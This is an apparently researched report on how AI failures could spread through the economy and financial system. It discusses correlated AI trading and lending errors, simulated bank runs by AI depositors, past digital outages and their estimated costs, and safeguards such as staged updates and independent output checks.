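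The larger problem is how the experiment defines herding. If a thousand copies of one model misread the same headline without looking at each other's trades, they would all sell together, but this would not be herding by that definition. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that they leave shared models aside. In a conference discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Haoyang Liu made the related point that almost everything an AI knows is public, so it is unclear what its private signal would be in a real market.

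Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, addressed the question that the Fed experiment had set aside. They gave seven models the same 64 market situations and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were correlated across models, more strongly for more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. As with firms that fail together, the correlated part does not average out. It made up 0.010 of a single trader's unexplained variance of 0.021, so adding more traders can remove at most about half of that variance.

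Similarity among AI traders can make prices more or less accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which the true value of an asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same commentary, which falsely described the stated value as 25 to 30 per cent too high. Prices now became less accurate as the number of AI traders rose, and with only AI traders the average error was five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 100 per cent when the commentary was harmless.

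A market with several different models is not much safer. In the simulations of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), traders who cycled through three models crashed the market after a headline in 92 per cent of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400. In another test, a crash that began elsewhere lowered prices by 9.2 per cent, and 400 agents running on DeepSeek increased the fall to 12.9 per cent.

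Laboratory markets without planted falsehoods give mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes AI traders who priced assets close to their true value in a game that reliably produces bubbles when people play it. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes AI traders who, like human investors, expected past price rises to continue, which measurably affected the market's stability. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that none of the studies it reviewed had applied the standard measures of herding to AI agents in live markets. The evidence is consistent with AI traders steadying a market when the information they share is right and unsettling it when that information is wrong, as it would be after a silent error in a widely used model or data feed.

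A fall in share prices reduces GDP only if it lasts. Suppose households in the illustrative country own shares worth 200, twice its annual GDP, and spend 3 cents less a year for each dollar of share value they lose. If AI traders deepened a market-wide crash by 3.7 percentage points, as the DeepSeek agents did in their simulation, households would lose 7.4 and spend about 0.06 less over a quarter, or 0.2 per cent of that quarter's GDP. If prices recovered the same afternoon, the effect would be close to zero.

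### The same lending error in many banks

A bank that misjudges borrowers loses money slowly, so this channel takes months to have an effect. Suppose a bank has lent 100 and holds 8 of capital against possible losses, the minimum its regulator allows. A faulty credit model approves loans it should have refused, and the bank loses 1. Its remaining capital of 7 can support only 87.5 of loans, so the bank has to raise new capital or cut its lending by about an eighth. If only one bank does this, its customers can borrow from another. If every bank uses the same faulty model, they all cut lending in the same months, and sound businesses lose their credit.

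Nagaraj and Lee (2026) generalize this argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. (Lee also co-wrote the herding experiment.) They prove that when many AI agents run on one underlying model, adding more agents cannot reduce the expected loss in the worst cases below a certain level. They add that errors can become correlated even without a shared model if agents defer more to one another under stress. Their numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting them to real data as the central open problem.

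Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, claims to have found such a link in the filings and accounts of American banks. Kikuchi estimates that a bank's return on equity rises when similar banks adopt generative AI, and that this effect is very strong for large banks. Kikuchi concludes that the largest banks have become "algorithmically coupled", so that a fault in a popular model could hit all of them together.

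The data cannot support that conclusion. Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter in any quarter when its filing contains a term from a list that includes "digital transformation" and "machine learning application" as well as "ChatGPT" and "Claude". A bank could qualify by describing a planned website upgrade as "digital transformation", or perhaps because its filing names a person called Claude. As with the filings that Yu and colleagues scored, a mention of AI does not show reliance on it.

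The paper treats two banks as connected if they are of similar size, without any information about whose AI they use. It measures profits rather than risk, and banks whose profits rise together when they invest in technology will not necessarily fail together. The sample sizes are also inconsistent. The paper reports complete data for 126 banks, which over 32 quarters could give at most 4,032 observations, but its tables list 24,270 for large banks, for small banks and for the whole sample. A separate estimate, that adopting AI lowers return on equity by 4.28 percentage points, is based on ten banks. The paper deserves almost no weight. The worry about shared credit models is based instead on the experiments showing that different models make the same mistakes, and nobody has yet shown how often banks leave credit decisions to them.

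### Depositors and investors who leave

A bank lends out most of what its depositors put in, so a sound bank can still fail if enough of them want their money on the same day. At Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day. Each was acting sensibly, since the last in the queue might get nothing.

A visible AI failure could start such a run, but an outage reduces the advantage of withdrawing first, because nobody can withdraw while the bank's systems are down. Eisenbach and colleagues make this point about cyberattacks and add that customers may instead pull money out of parts of the bank that still work, or out of other banks that they suspect of having the same problem. That suspicion would be reasonable if the banks shared an AI model. Once newspapers name the provider, depositors will want to know which other banks use it.

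AI agents that manage money for their owners could make bank runs faster, and they don't seem much less likely than people to join one. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with 15 AI depositors over 12 rounds. The bank paid withdrawals from cash at first and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal weakened it. It would have survived if the depositors had kept their money in. It failed in 77 per cent of simulations across seven leading models, and in every simulation with four of them. When the depositors could form a coalition whose members promised not to withdraw, the failure rate fell to 26 per cent.

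The researchers chose settings under which the bank could either survive or fail, so 77 per cent is not a forecast for real banks. Every depositor in a run also used the same model, and none could see the others' decisions.

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared two kinds of AI investor in a game about withdrawing from a mutual fund. Simple algorithms that learn by trial and error, which are already common in trading, withdrew too often once the fund carried some risk of default, because a few bad experiences made them avoid staying invested. Language models handled default risk well, withdrawing when the fund was weak and staying when it was strong. In between, where the right choice depends on what others do, identical models formed different beliefs and the outcome became hard to predict. The bank in Fu and colleagues' experiment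 was in that middle range. A bank with plenty of cash and good loans would probably be safe from both kinds of investor, but a bank whose accounts were just found to contain three weeks of errors might not be.

### What the authorities can and cannot see

Official bodies list much the same dangers and say they can't yet measure them. In October, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which coordinates national financial authorities, published a report on how to monitor AI in finance. It assessed financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers by how critical each supplier is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a firm could switch. The FSB had earlier named dependence on outside suppliers, correlated markets, cyberattacks and poor control of models as the main vulnerabilities. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up*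 (2025), the FSB described monitoring as at an "early stage" and said a lack of data and transparency made these vulnerabilities particularly hard to track. In June 2026, it published a consultation on advice for firms, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee set out a similar list in April 2025, including the possibility that a weakness in widely used models would lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and misprice credit. The International Monetary Fund said in October 2024 that AI could make markets more efficient but also more volatile under stress. A Federal Reserve speech in November 2025 likewise said that generative AI in trading could either increase or decrease stability. Stephen Cecchetti and colleagues said in a 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board that the opacity of AI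 models is an important risk in its own right.

None of these bodies has published an estimate of lost GDP. The table shows why by listing what an analyst would need for each channel and the closest information available.

| Channel | What an analyst needs to know | Nearest available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Share of each bank's payments that wait for a rented model | Lists of the banks each technology supplier serves |
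| Trading | Share of orders that come from each model | Simulations and laboratory markets |
| Lending | Which banks assess borrowers with the same model | Mentions of AI in company filings |
| Withdrawals | How much money AI agents can move without asking | Counts of agent-run accounts at single brokers |

The last row is starting to matter. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* equates 1,500 agents to about 1 per cent of the agent-run trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, which implies that Robinhood had roughly 150,000 such accounts.

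### When lost income becomes lost spending

A failure can also spread when people stop spending. In 2022 the economists Veronica Guerrieri, Guido Lorenzoni, Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning asked whether closing part of an economy, as happened in the pandemic, could cause a slump in the part that stays open. They showed that it can in a model with several sectors, but not in one where everyone makes the same product.

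Suppose 100 workers each earn 1 and spend it evenly across everything the country makes, and a sector employing 20 of them closes. Businesses in the open sectors used to sell 80, including 16 to the workers who have now lost their pay. If those workers have no savings, the open businesses lose those sales. The other 80 workers used to spend 16 on the closed sector's products. If they spend all of it on other goods instead, the open businesses still sell 80 and the shock spreads no further. If they keep the money, the open businesses sell only 64, a fall of 20 per cent, even though nothing has disrupted their own operations. They then lay off staff, who also spend less.

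Whether spending collapses therefore depends on how easily buyers can replace the products that are no longer available, and on how many people live from one payday to the next. The elasticity of substitution matters again, but here it describes households' choices among products rather than firms' choices among inputs, as in Scenario A.

Three days is usually too short for any of this to happen. Most employees are still paid their usual salary when the software is down, and few firms lay people off over a fault that engineers expect to fix within days. Most shoppers who put off a purchase make it the following week. Suppose that people who lose income cut their spending in the same quarter by a share m of the loss, that output falls by the same amount, and that this repeats in further rounds. The total loss is then the first loss divided by 1 − m. If m is 0.1, which seems high for three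 days, Scenario A's loss rises from 0.31 per cent to 0.34 per cent. If m is 0.4, as it might be in a month-long failure with layoffs, a first loss of the same size rises to 0.52 per cent and passes the threshold.

Payroll is an exception, because a failure there can cut spending even though nobody has lost any income. Suppose half the country's workers are due their monthly pay on the first day of the outage and get it three days late. If a quarter of them have no savings and halve their spending while they wait, household spending falls by 0.3 per cent of a quarter's GDP. Households make up some of that spending once they are paid, but they don't make up most of the missed restaurant meals. The same outage a week after payday would have almost no such effect.

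Scenario B works more slowly. Firms that discover errors in three weeks of invoices don't know how much cash they have, and a cautious manager may put off hiring and orders until the accounts are right. Corrections take a month or more, which is long enough for the delay to affect suppliers. However, a firm that has been undercharging may be better off than it thought.

### What emergency lending changes

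A central bank can do most about the missing payments. The money is still in the stricken bank's account at the central bank, which can lend the same amount to the banks that are short, take good assets as security, and be repaid when the delayed payments go out. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate the shortfall at $122 billion on the first day of an attack on a large bank and an average of $1 trillion by the fifth. The Federal Reserve could lend even the larger amount, though it was about a fifth of its balance sheet at the time. Banks that expect such loans also have less reason to hoard cash, and hoarding spreads the problem from one bank to the others.

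Loans to banks don't directly help the affected bank's customers. A restaurant whose account is frozen still can't pay its food supplier, unless the supplier will wait or another bank offers the restaurant an overdraft. Most investment funds and trading firms can't borrow from the central bank in the ordinary way, so a wave of AI-driven selling needs a different response, such as buying the assets they are selling.

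Central bank lending works least well when banks' records are wrong. A central bank normally lends to banks that are short of cash but sound, and after a silent error it may not be able to tell which banks those are. In Eisenbach and colleagues' simulation, if the missing payments never arrived and became losses, the hardest-hit banks (those at the 95th percentile) would lose 37 per cent of their core capital, which a loan can't replace. The researchers suggest that the authorities might have to close banks briefly while staff rebuild the records, or suspend the rules on how much cash banks must hold. Closing banks would stop depositors from withdrawing their money, but it would also stop wages and card payments at every closed bank, including those whose records were fine.

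## Testing the estimate against past outages

No AI failure has yet stopped half of a country's business services for three days, so nobody can check Scenario A against a real case. But cyberattacks, faulty updates and cloud outages have stopped many firms at once, and analysts have estimated the cost of most of these failures. Scenario A costs between 0.08 and 0.31 per cent of a quarter's GDP once firms have caught up on half the lost work. If real failures of similar reach cost far less, that estimate is probably too high.

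### Failures that started with a supplier, 2017 to 2025

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 began with an update to M.E.Doc, a program that most Ukrainian companies used for their tax accounts. Hackers, whom the American and British governments later identified as Russian military, had hidden destructive code in the update. Within hours the code had spread from Ukrainian offices into the networks of multinationals such as the shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. A White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion worldwide.

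Ukraine's finance minister suggested at the time that the attack could cost the country about half a per cent of its yearly GDP. If the whole loss fell in one quarter, it would be 2 per cent of that quarter's output, four times the threshold for an economy-wide shock. But a minister's early guess is weak evidence, and Ukrainian GDP kept growing at a little over 2 per cent a year throughout 2017.

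Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva compared customers of the companies that NotPetya hit with similar firms whose suppliers had escaped the attack. The customers together lost about four times as much profit as the companies hit directly. Those with few alternative suppliers lost more, and many customers relied on cash and bank credit lines to cope with the disruption. Barrot and Sauvagnat found a smaller ratio for natural disasters, with customers losing $2.40 in sales for each dollar their suppliers lost, though sales and profits are not directly comparable.

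Two attacks in 2024 hit companies that do clerical work for a whole industry. In February, hackers broke into Change Healthcare, which passes insurance claims between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Its owner, UnitedHealth, kept the main systems offline for weeks and put its own costs for the year at about $3.1 billion. It also lent about $9 billion to hospitals and doctors who were waiting for claims to be paid, so the missing payments were about three times as large as the reported cost. In June, American car dealers lost the use of CDK Global's software for about three weeks after a hack. Tech Economy reports that Anderson Economic Group, a Michigan firm that estimates the cost of disruptions such as strikes, put the loss at $1 billion.

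On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024), but airlines, banks and hospitals relied on many of them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update quickly, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Delta Air Lines lost as much as $500 million in five days, according to WGLT's *Delta's CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024).

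Cloud companies had two large outages in October 2025. On the 20th, a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of Amazon's databases in Virginia disrupted online services for about 15 hours. Nine days later, a mistaken configuration change disrupted Microsoft's cloud for about eight hours.

The Jaguar Land Rover attack had the largest measured effect on a national economy. At the end of August 2025, hackers forced the British car maker to shut down its systems, and its factories stopped production for about five weeks. Parts makers whose own systems still worked lost a main customer. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which classifies attacks for the British insurance industry, put the cost at £1.9 billion across about 5,000 organisations. The Office for National Statistics found that British vehicle production fell by 28.6 per cent in September, which took 0.17 percentage points off that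 month's GDP. Spread over the quarter, that is about 0.06 points.

### Six days in November 2026

On Thursday 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, stopped working for most of its users worldwide. Teams, SharePoint and the AI assistant Copilot also failed or lost features. Microsoft's preliminary report put the disruption at 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to *Microsoft’s Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026). CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, counted about 18 hours of severe disruption and 38 hours in all.

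Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains how it happened. Requests to Exchange mailboxes pass through gateway servers, and the software on those servers had a hidden defect that made them freeze under heavy load. On that Thursday, planned maintenance had taken some capacity out of use, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto the same gateways, and North American offices were at their busiest. Without the defect, the gateways would have handled the load. When some froze, the system sent their traffic to the rest, which had the same defect and were now under heavier load. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the gateways had stopped responding.

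Other organisations had failures over the next five days. The table lists the causes they gave for their own failures, as reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites* (Frank, 2026) and *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026).

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause it gave |
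|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic communications | A flood of network traffic destabilised old equipment |
| 13 November | Workday | Timekeeping, payroll and benefits records | A problem in its disaster-recovery system affected connections to live databases |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and account access | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures | A technology problem |
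| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A network for classified messages | None beyond "scheduled routine maintenance" |

The FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. *Could everything be broken?* (Sullivan, 2026) reported that, according to officials, a technology upgrade had overloaded the old equipment and caused gaps in radar and communications. Frank counts 20,000 grounded flights, and the FAA's administrator did not expect schedules to return to normal until late Sunday.

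Workday sells payroll and personnel software to other firms, so its outage is the most similar of these to the failures considered here. It lasted from Friday to Saturday. Employers usually send a pay run to the bank a day or more before payday, so such a short outage probably delayed few wages.

JPMorgan's bug delayed payments for its customers and for other people sending money to accounts there. Eisenbach and colleagues had simulated a much worse failure, in which one of the five most active banks sent no payments for a day.

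Microsoft said that AI and agents did not cause its outage. The other organisations did not mention AI when they explained their outages, but they did not rule it out either. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing, but nobody has published evidence of this. The government said there was no sign that the failures were connected or that attackers had caused them.

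Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that cascading failures like Microsoft's had been happening for decades and had nothing to do with AI-written code. Data from Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, suggest that the outages that week were unusually large but not unusually frequent. Americans sent it nearly 6 million reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in a year, but it recorded three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

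### Flaws found with AI and repaired in a hurry

AI may have contributed indirectly, by finding security flaws faster than firms can safely repair them. In October 2026, researchers using AI helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites. The NSA told organisations to install the repair at once or take their systems offline, and attackers were exploiting the flaws within days, according to *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026). In November, the start-up Calif announced that AI had helped it find a flaw in Java, which many large companies depend on, and American authorities again urged everyone to update.

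Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, used to let other organisations install a repair first, in case it broke something. Waiting is no longer safe if attackers will use the flaw within days. There are also many more repairs to install. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November, and Apple fixed more than 300 in a single release in October.

Suppose each repair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious failure at a given firm. A firm that installs 100 repairs a month then has about a 1 per cent chance of a failure each month, and one that installs 1,100 has about a 10 per cent chance. Installing repairs faster therefore raises each firm's chance of failure, and it also raises the correlation between failures at different firms. When firms install a repair over several weeks, the first ones to have trouble warn the rest. If they all install it on the same day, any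 failures happen together.

This kind of correlated failure can hit firms that use no AI. A payroll bureau that does everything by hand except its website still has to install the PHP repair. All four shares that measure a sector's reliance on AI would be zero for such a firm, so an analyst who looked only at them would miss the risk.

The evidence that hurried repairs caused the November outages is thin. It is strongest for the NSA, because Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including some at the NSA, had failed to come back up after the PHP repairs. The agency itself mentioned only routine maintenance. Adam Segal argues more generally in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* (2026) that people rushing to fix systems are inadvertently breaking them.

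The Microsoft outage fits this explanation badly. The defect came from a repair that Microsoft had begun installing over the summer, but it caused no comparable failure until several ordinary conditions coincided in November. Waiting a few more weeks would not have revealed it. Microsoft has not explained what the repair was for, so it may have been unrelated to security. The FAA's trouble began with an equipment upgrade.

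### What the failures cost

CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports Anderson Economic Group's estimate that the November outages cost the United States more than $6 billion. According to a more detailed account on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026), the Microsoft outage affected about 420 million people and cost about $7 billion worldwide, and the ground stop cost $1.9 billion. Together they cost $6.1 billion within the United States, which leaves $4.2 billion as the American share of the Microsoft loss.

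The table compares these figures with estimates for the earlier failures. It gives each loss as a share of one quarter's GDP, as if the whole loss had fallen in that quarter, which makes the longer events look somewhat worse than they were.

| Event | Cause | Sectors hit | Duration | Estimated loss | Share of a quarter's GDP | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Attack through tax software | Shipping, drugs, parcels, Ukrainian business | Weeks | $10 billion | 0.05% (world) | White House |
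| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Attack | Hospitals, pharmacies | Weeks to months | $3.1 billion | 0.04% (US) | UnitedHealth, own costs only |
| CDK Global, 2024 | Attack | Car dealers | 3 weeks | $1 billion | 0.01% (US) | Anderson |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | Airlines, banks, hospitals | 1 to 5 days | $5.4 billion | 0.07% (US) | Parametrix, Fortune 500 firms only |
| Amazon cloud, 2025 | Software fault | Online services | 15 hours | $0.5 to 0.65 billion | Under 0.01% (US) | Parametrix |
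| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Attack | Car making | 5 weeks | £1.9 billion | 0.25% (UK) | Cyber Monitoring Centre |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Hidden defect | Offices in every sector | 1 day | $4.2 billion | 0.05% (US) | Anderson |
| Ground stop, 2026 | Overloaded equipment | Airlines | Over 4 hours | $1.9 billion | 0.02% (US) | Anderson |

None of the past outages cost as much as 0.5 per cent of a quarter's GDP, the threshold for an economy-wide shock. The two November events together cost 0.08 per cent of a quarter's GDP, or 0.02 per cent of a year's. In the United States the threshold is $39 billion, more than six times their combined cost.

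The event that came closest stopped a British car maker for five weeks. It did not involve a company that sells office services, and Britain's economy is about a tenth the size of America's. A failure at a national payroll or payments provider could therefore matter more in a small country, where one firm may serve most of the market.

### Outages and natural disasters

Anderson's comparison with natural disasters holds for ordinary disasters. The US government lists about 400 weather disasters from 1980 to 2024 that cost at least $1 billion each. About half were severe storms, which cost an average of $2.5 billion each after adjusting for inflation, less than half as much as the November outages. Hurricanes cost an average of about $23 billion, nearly four times as much as the outages.

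CBS News also reports Anderson's finding that November was the second-costliest month of the century. That ranking must cover only disruptions such as outages and blackouts, because Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage in August 2005.

Cost totals for storms and outages also measure different things. A storm's total is mostly the value of destroyed buildings, which is not subtracted from GDP, and rebuilding them later adds to GDP. An outage destroys no property, so its cost is mostly lost work. A hurricane with a total four times as large could therefore reduce a quarter's output by less than an outage does.

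The blackout that hit the north-eastern United States and Canada in August 2003 is a fairer comparison, because it also stopped work without destroying much. Anderson put its cost at $10.7 billion in today's money. The economy was smaller then, so this was about 0.2 per cent of that quarter's GDP, nearly three times the share lost in November 2026. American GDP still grew at an annual rate of almost 7 per cent that quarter, one of the fastest rates of the decade.

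### How such estimates go wrong

Estimates of the worldwide cost of the CrowdStrike outage differ by a factor of 15. Anderson put the worldwide cost at $1 billion on the day of the outage. The insurance company Parametrix put the cost to Fortune 500 companies alone at $5.4 billion, as Gorelick (2024) reported. Parametrix's chief executive gave Reuters a worldwide estimate of about $15 billion, according to TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions*.

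Analysts can easily count the same loss twice. Adding up every firm's lost sales, for example, would overstate the loss by 45 per cent in the toy country and by more than half in the United States, because each firm's sales include what it paid its suppliers. Compensation can also be counted twice. *We Let the World Down* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft expects to lose more than $200 million in revenue from the outage, and that an outside estimate is close to $500 million. Any part of this that is credits for customers moves money from Microsoft to them and is not an extra loss to the country.

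Some apparent losses even add to GDP. Sullivan describes a man stranded at Newark airport who had a few beers with his brother and spent the night in a hotel. He would surely call the beers and the hotel room costs of the ground stop, but they count as sales in GDP.

The largest thing an estimate can leave out is the work people make up after an outage. A clerk who answers Thursday's emails on Monday has lost little, but an estimate based on hours without email would count the whole delay as lost output. The day after the Microsoft outage began, Kevin Sylwester, an economist at Southern Illinois University, said the total effect would be small if activity rebounded quickly, and doubted that anyone would later see a blip in the national data (quoted in SIU News' *SIU experts*, 2026). His forecast depends on the outage being an isolated event.

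The estimate for the Jaguar Land Rover attack can be compared with official data. The drop in vehicle production took about £0.4 billion off British GDP in September, less than a quarter of the £1.9 billion estimate. The estimate also includes October, the months of recovery, and losses at dealers and suppliers outside the car industry. But even if the full effect on GDP was twice the September figure, it would still be less than half the estimate.

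Dividing an estimate by the number of people or flights affected is a quick way to check whether it is plausible. Anderson's $7 billion estimate for Microsoft comes to about $17 for each of the 420 million users. At the $80 of output per hour assumed for Scenario B's corrections, that is about 12 minutes' work, which seems reasonable for a day without email. The split between countries is odder, because the United States accounts for 60 per cent of the worldwide loss even though Europe and Asia lost most of Friday's working day and, according to Microsoft, American service was back before the stock market opened.

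The ground-stop figure is harder to judge. Spread over 20,000 flights, $1.9 billion is $95,000 a flight, or more than $600 a passenger on a plane carrying 150 people. That is a lot for passengers who mostly arrived late. In 2025 Airlines for America, the airlines' trade association, estimated in its *News Updates* that cutting a tenth of flights would cost the country $285 million to $580 million a day. At those rates, $1.9 billion is the cost of cancelling between a third and two thirds of a day's flights. That is possible, since the disruption ran through the weekend, but an airline lobby has reason to estimate high costs.

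Insurance estimates are also difficult to use because many of the people who make them sell insurance or advice about it. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) lists CyberCube at the low end of that range and the insurance broker Acrisure at the top. Brokers gain when clients fear an outage enough to buy cover, and insurers would rather not alarm their shareholders. But Marsh Re, which is also part of a broker, expected little impact on the market. The spread probably depends as much on how many customers each analyst assumed were affected as on these incentives.

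Insured losses are also a poor guide to lost output. Many policies pay only after 8 or 12 hours of interruption, so a seven-hour AI outage such as OpenAI's in July 2026 might produce no claims, even if it stopped work at thousands of firms.

Hinton reports a test of an extreme case by Cyberwrite, a firm that sells risk analysis to insurers. Cyberwrite scanned 50,000 companies, found that half used Exchange Online, and assumed that these companies earned nothing for 24 hours. The estimated loss was between $7.4 billion and $8.5 billion, with about 4 per cent of the affected companies accounting for more than 70 per cent of it. This estimate is an upper limit, like Elliott and Jackson's bound for missing inputs. Anderson's estimate for the whole world is lower than Cyberwrite's upper limit for 25,000 companies, which implies that most businesses kept working.

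### Scenario A against the record

An average working day in the United States produces about $126 billion of output. The Microsoft outage cost 3.3 per cent of that by Anderson's estimate, and the CrowdStrike outage cost 4.6 per cent by Parametrix's. Scenario A's daily loss is 3.4 per cent by Hulten's rule, 4.8 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5, and 13.1 per cent with an elasticity of 0.2. The two lower figures seem to fit these outages better, particularly since most of the errors described above make estimates too high.

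That reading assumes that email is as large an input as the services in Scenario A. The revenue figures in Ehsan's report imply that Microsoft's business customers pay about $24 billion a quarter for its office services, or 0.08 per cent of world GDP. If other companies' customers pay as much again, the whole input is worth about 0.16 per cent of GDP, a thirtieth of the input in Scenario A. With that share and half of the input missing, the formula for Scenario A gives a daily loss of 3.3 per cent only if the elasticity is about 0.1. The same outage can therefore support a high elasticity or a very low one, depending on the value assigned to email.

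The outage confirms that spending on a service understates its importance. Customers pay Microsoft about $0.4 billion for a working day of its office services, and Anderson's estimate of the loss is nearly 20 times that. Even if the estimate is four times too high, the loss was several times what customers paid.

If an outage cost as much per day as the Microsoft outage and none of the lost work were made up later, the United States would reach the threshold after about nine working days. Hulten's rule gives the same result for Scenario A.

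### Whether AI would follow the same pattern

CyberCube expected small claims from the Microsoft outage for reasons that may not apply to AI. As Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage* explains, firms switched easily to other ways of communicating, the outage corrupted no data, and most businesses don't need email to complete a sale. A payments company that lets a model approve transactions and no longer employs the people who used to do it would have no such substitute if the model failed, and sales would stop within minutes.

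Every event in the table was also obvious at once, so the table provides no evidence about silent errors like the one in Scenario B. NotPetya is the closest match, because it destroyed records as well as stopping work, and its effects lasted for weeks.

Repairs could also cause failures that used to be separate to happen together. Email, payroll, air travel and a large bank all failed within six days in November 2026, apparently by coincidence. If an urgent repair to a widely used program had broken all four on the same morning, the bank's staff could not have telephoned a working payroll company for help, and travellers could not have moved their meetings online.

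The short record is also weak evidence about rare events. Apart from Ukraine in 2017, no digital failure reached the threshold in nine years. Even if such a failure had a 20 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in nine years would be about 13 per cent.

AI failures will probably stay as small as the other outages, at least for now. The Microsoft outage reached about half of all firms in Cyberwrite's sample, and far more of their employees used email every hour than use any AI model. Only about a fifth of American firms reported using AI in the spring of 2026, and most of those used it to help staff who could carry on without it. Firms would have to depend on an AI provider much more than they do today for its failure to stop as much work as the Microsoft outage did.

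AI outages have also been shorter than most of the events in the table. OpenAI's worst, in June 2025, was over in 15 hours, and the overlapping failure of three chatbots in September 2026 ended the same morning. The longest disruptions in the table followed attacks that damaged systems or forced companies to shut them down, and the companies had to rebuild before restarting. A similar attack could take an AI provider offline for weeks, but its customers would have that time to switch to another model. Hospitals that used Change Healthcare found it difficult to switch because few other companies could process their claims.

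## Choosing safeguards and judging whether they work

A firm can protect itself against AI failures in several ways, but no safeguard helps equally with outages, silent errors and misbehaviour.

| Safeguard | Outage | Silent error | Misbehaviour | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged updates | Help if an update caused it | Help if the first stage lasts long enough | Help if an update changed the agent | Improvements arrive later |
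| Output checks that don't use the same model | No help | Main defence | Catch some altered records | Staff time |
| Second provider | Main defence | Little help | No help | Building and testing everything twice |
| Staff who can do the work by hand | Keep urgent work going | Correct the errors | Re-enter lost records | Wages and practice time |
| Rehearsed shutdowns | Test the switch and the staff | No help unless the firm plants errors | Test whether backups can be restored | Work lost during the test |

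### Staged updates and urgent repairs

In a staged release, a provider sends an update to a few customers first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike sent its faulty July 2024 update to all its customers at about the same time. If 1 per cent had received it first, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

The first stage of a rollout has to last longer than a fault takes to show. An hour is enough to reveal a crash, but in Scenario B customers take 15 working days to notice the errors. A one-day first stage would find nothing, and everyone would have the faulty update on the second day. The provider could find the fault sooner by running the old and new versions on the same invoices and comparing the results. A firm that rents a model can do the same if the provider sells dated versions that don't change. The firm can test the arrangement by planting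 a harmless mistake in an update and timing how long its staff take to notice and undo it.

Careful staging conflicts with the need to install security repairs quickly. Suppose a repair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious failure, and waiting a week to see how other firms fare halves that chance. Waiting then avoids one failure in every 20,000 repairs. If an attack would do as much harm as a bad repair, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack during that week is below 1 in 20,000. Attackers were using the PHP flaws within days, so waiting was the worse choice for those flaws.

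Most of the flaws that Microsoft fixed in November were probably less urgent. A firm can immediately repair the flaws that attackers can reach from the internet and repair the rest in stages. Even when a repair is urgent, the firm can update half its servers in the morning and half in the afternoon, so that some keep running if the repair is faulty. Providers could also ship changes to a model's behaviour separately from security repairs, so that customers could delay the changes without delaying the repairs. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reports calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

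### Checking the output

A firm can catch silent errors by comparing the model's output with something the model did not produce. A second language model is a weak check because it may well make the same mistake. Ordinary accounting controls work better. A short program can recalculate the tax on every invoice from the published rates, and a clerk can compare the month's totals with the bank statement.

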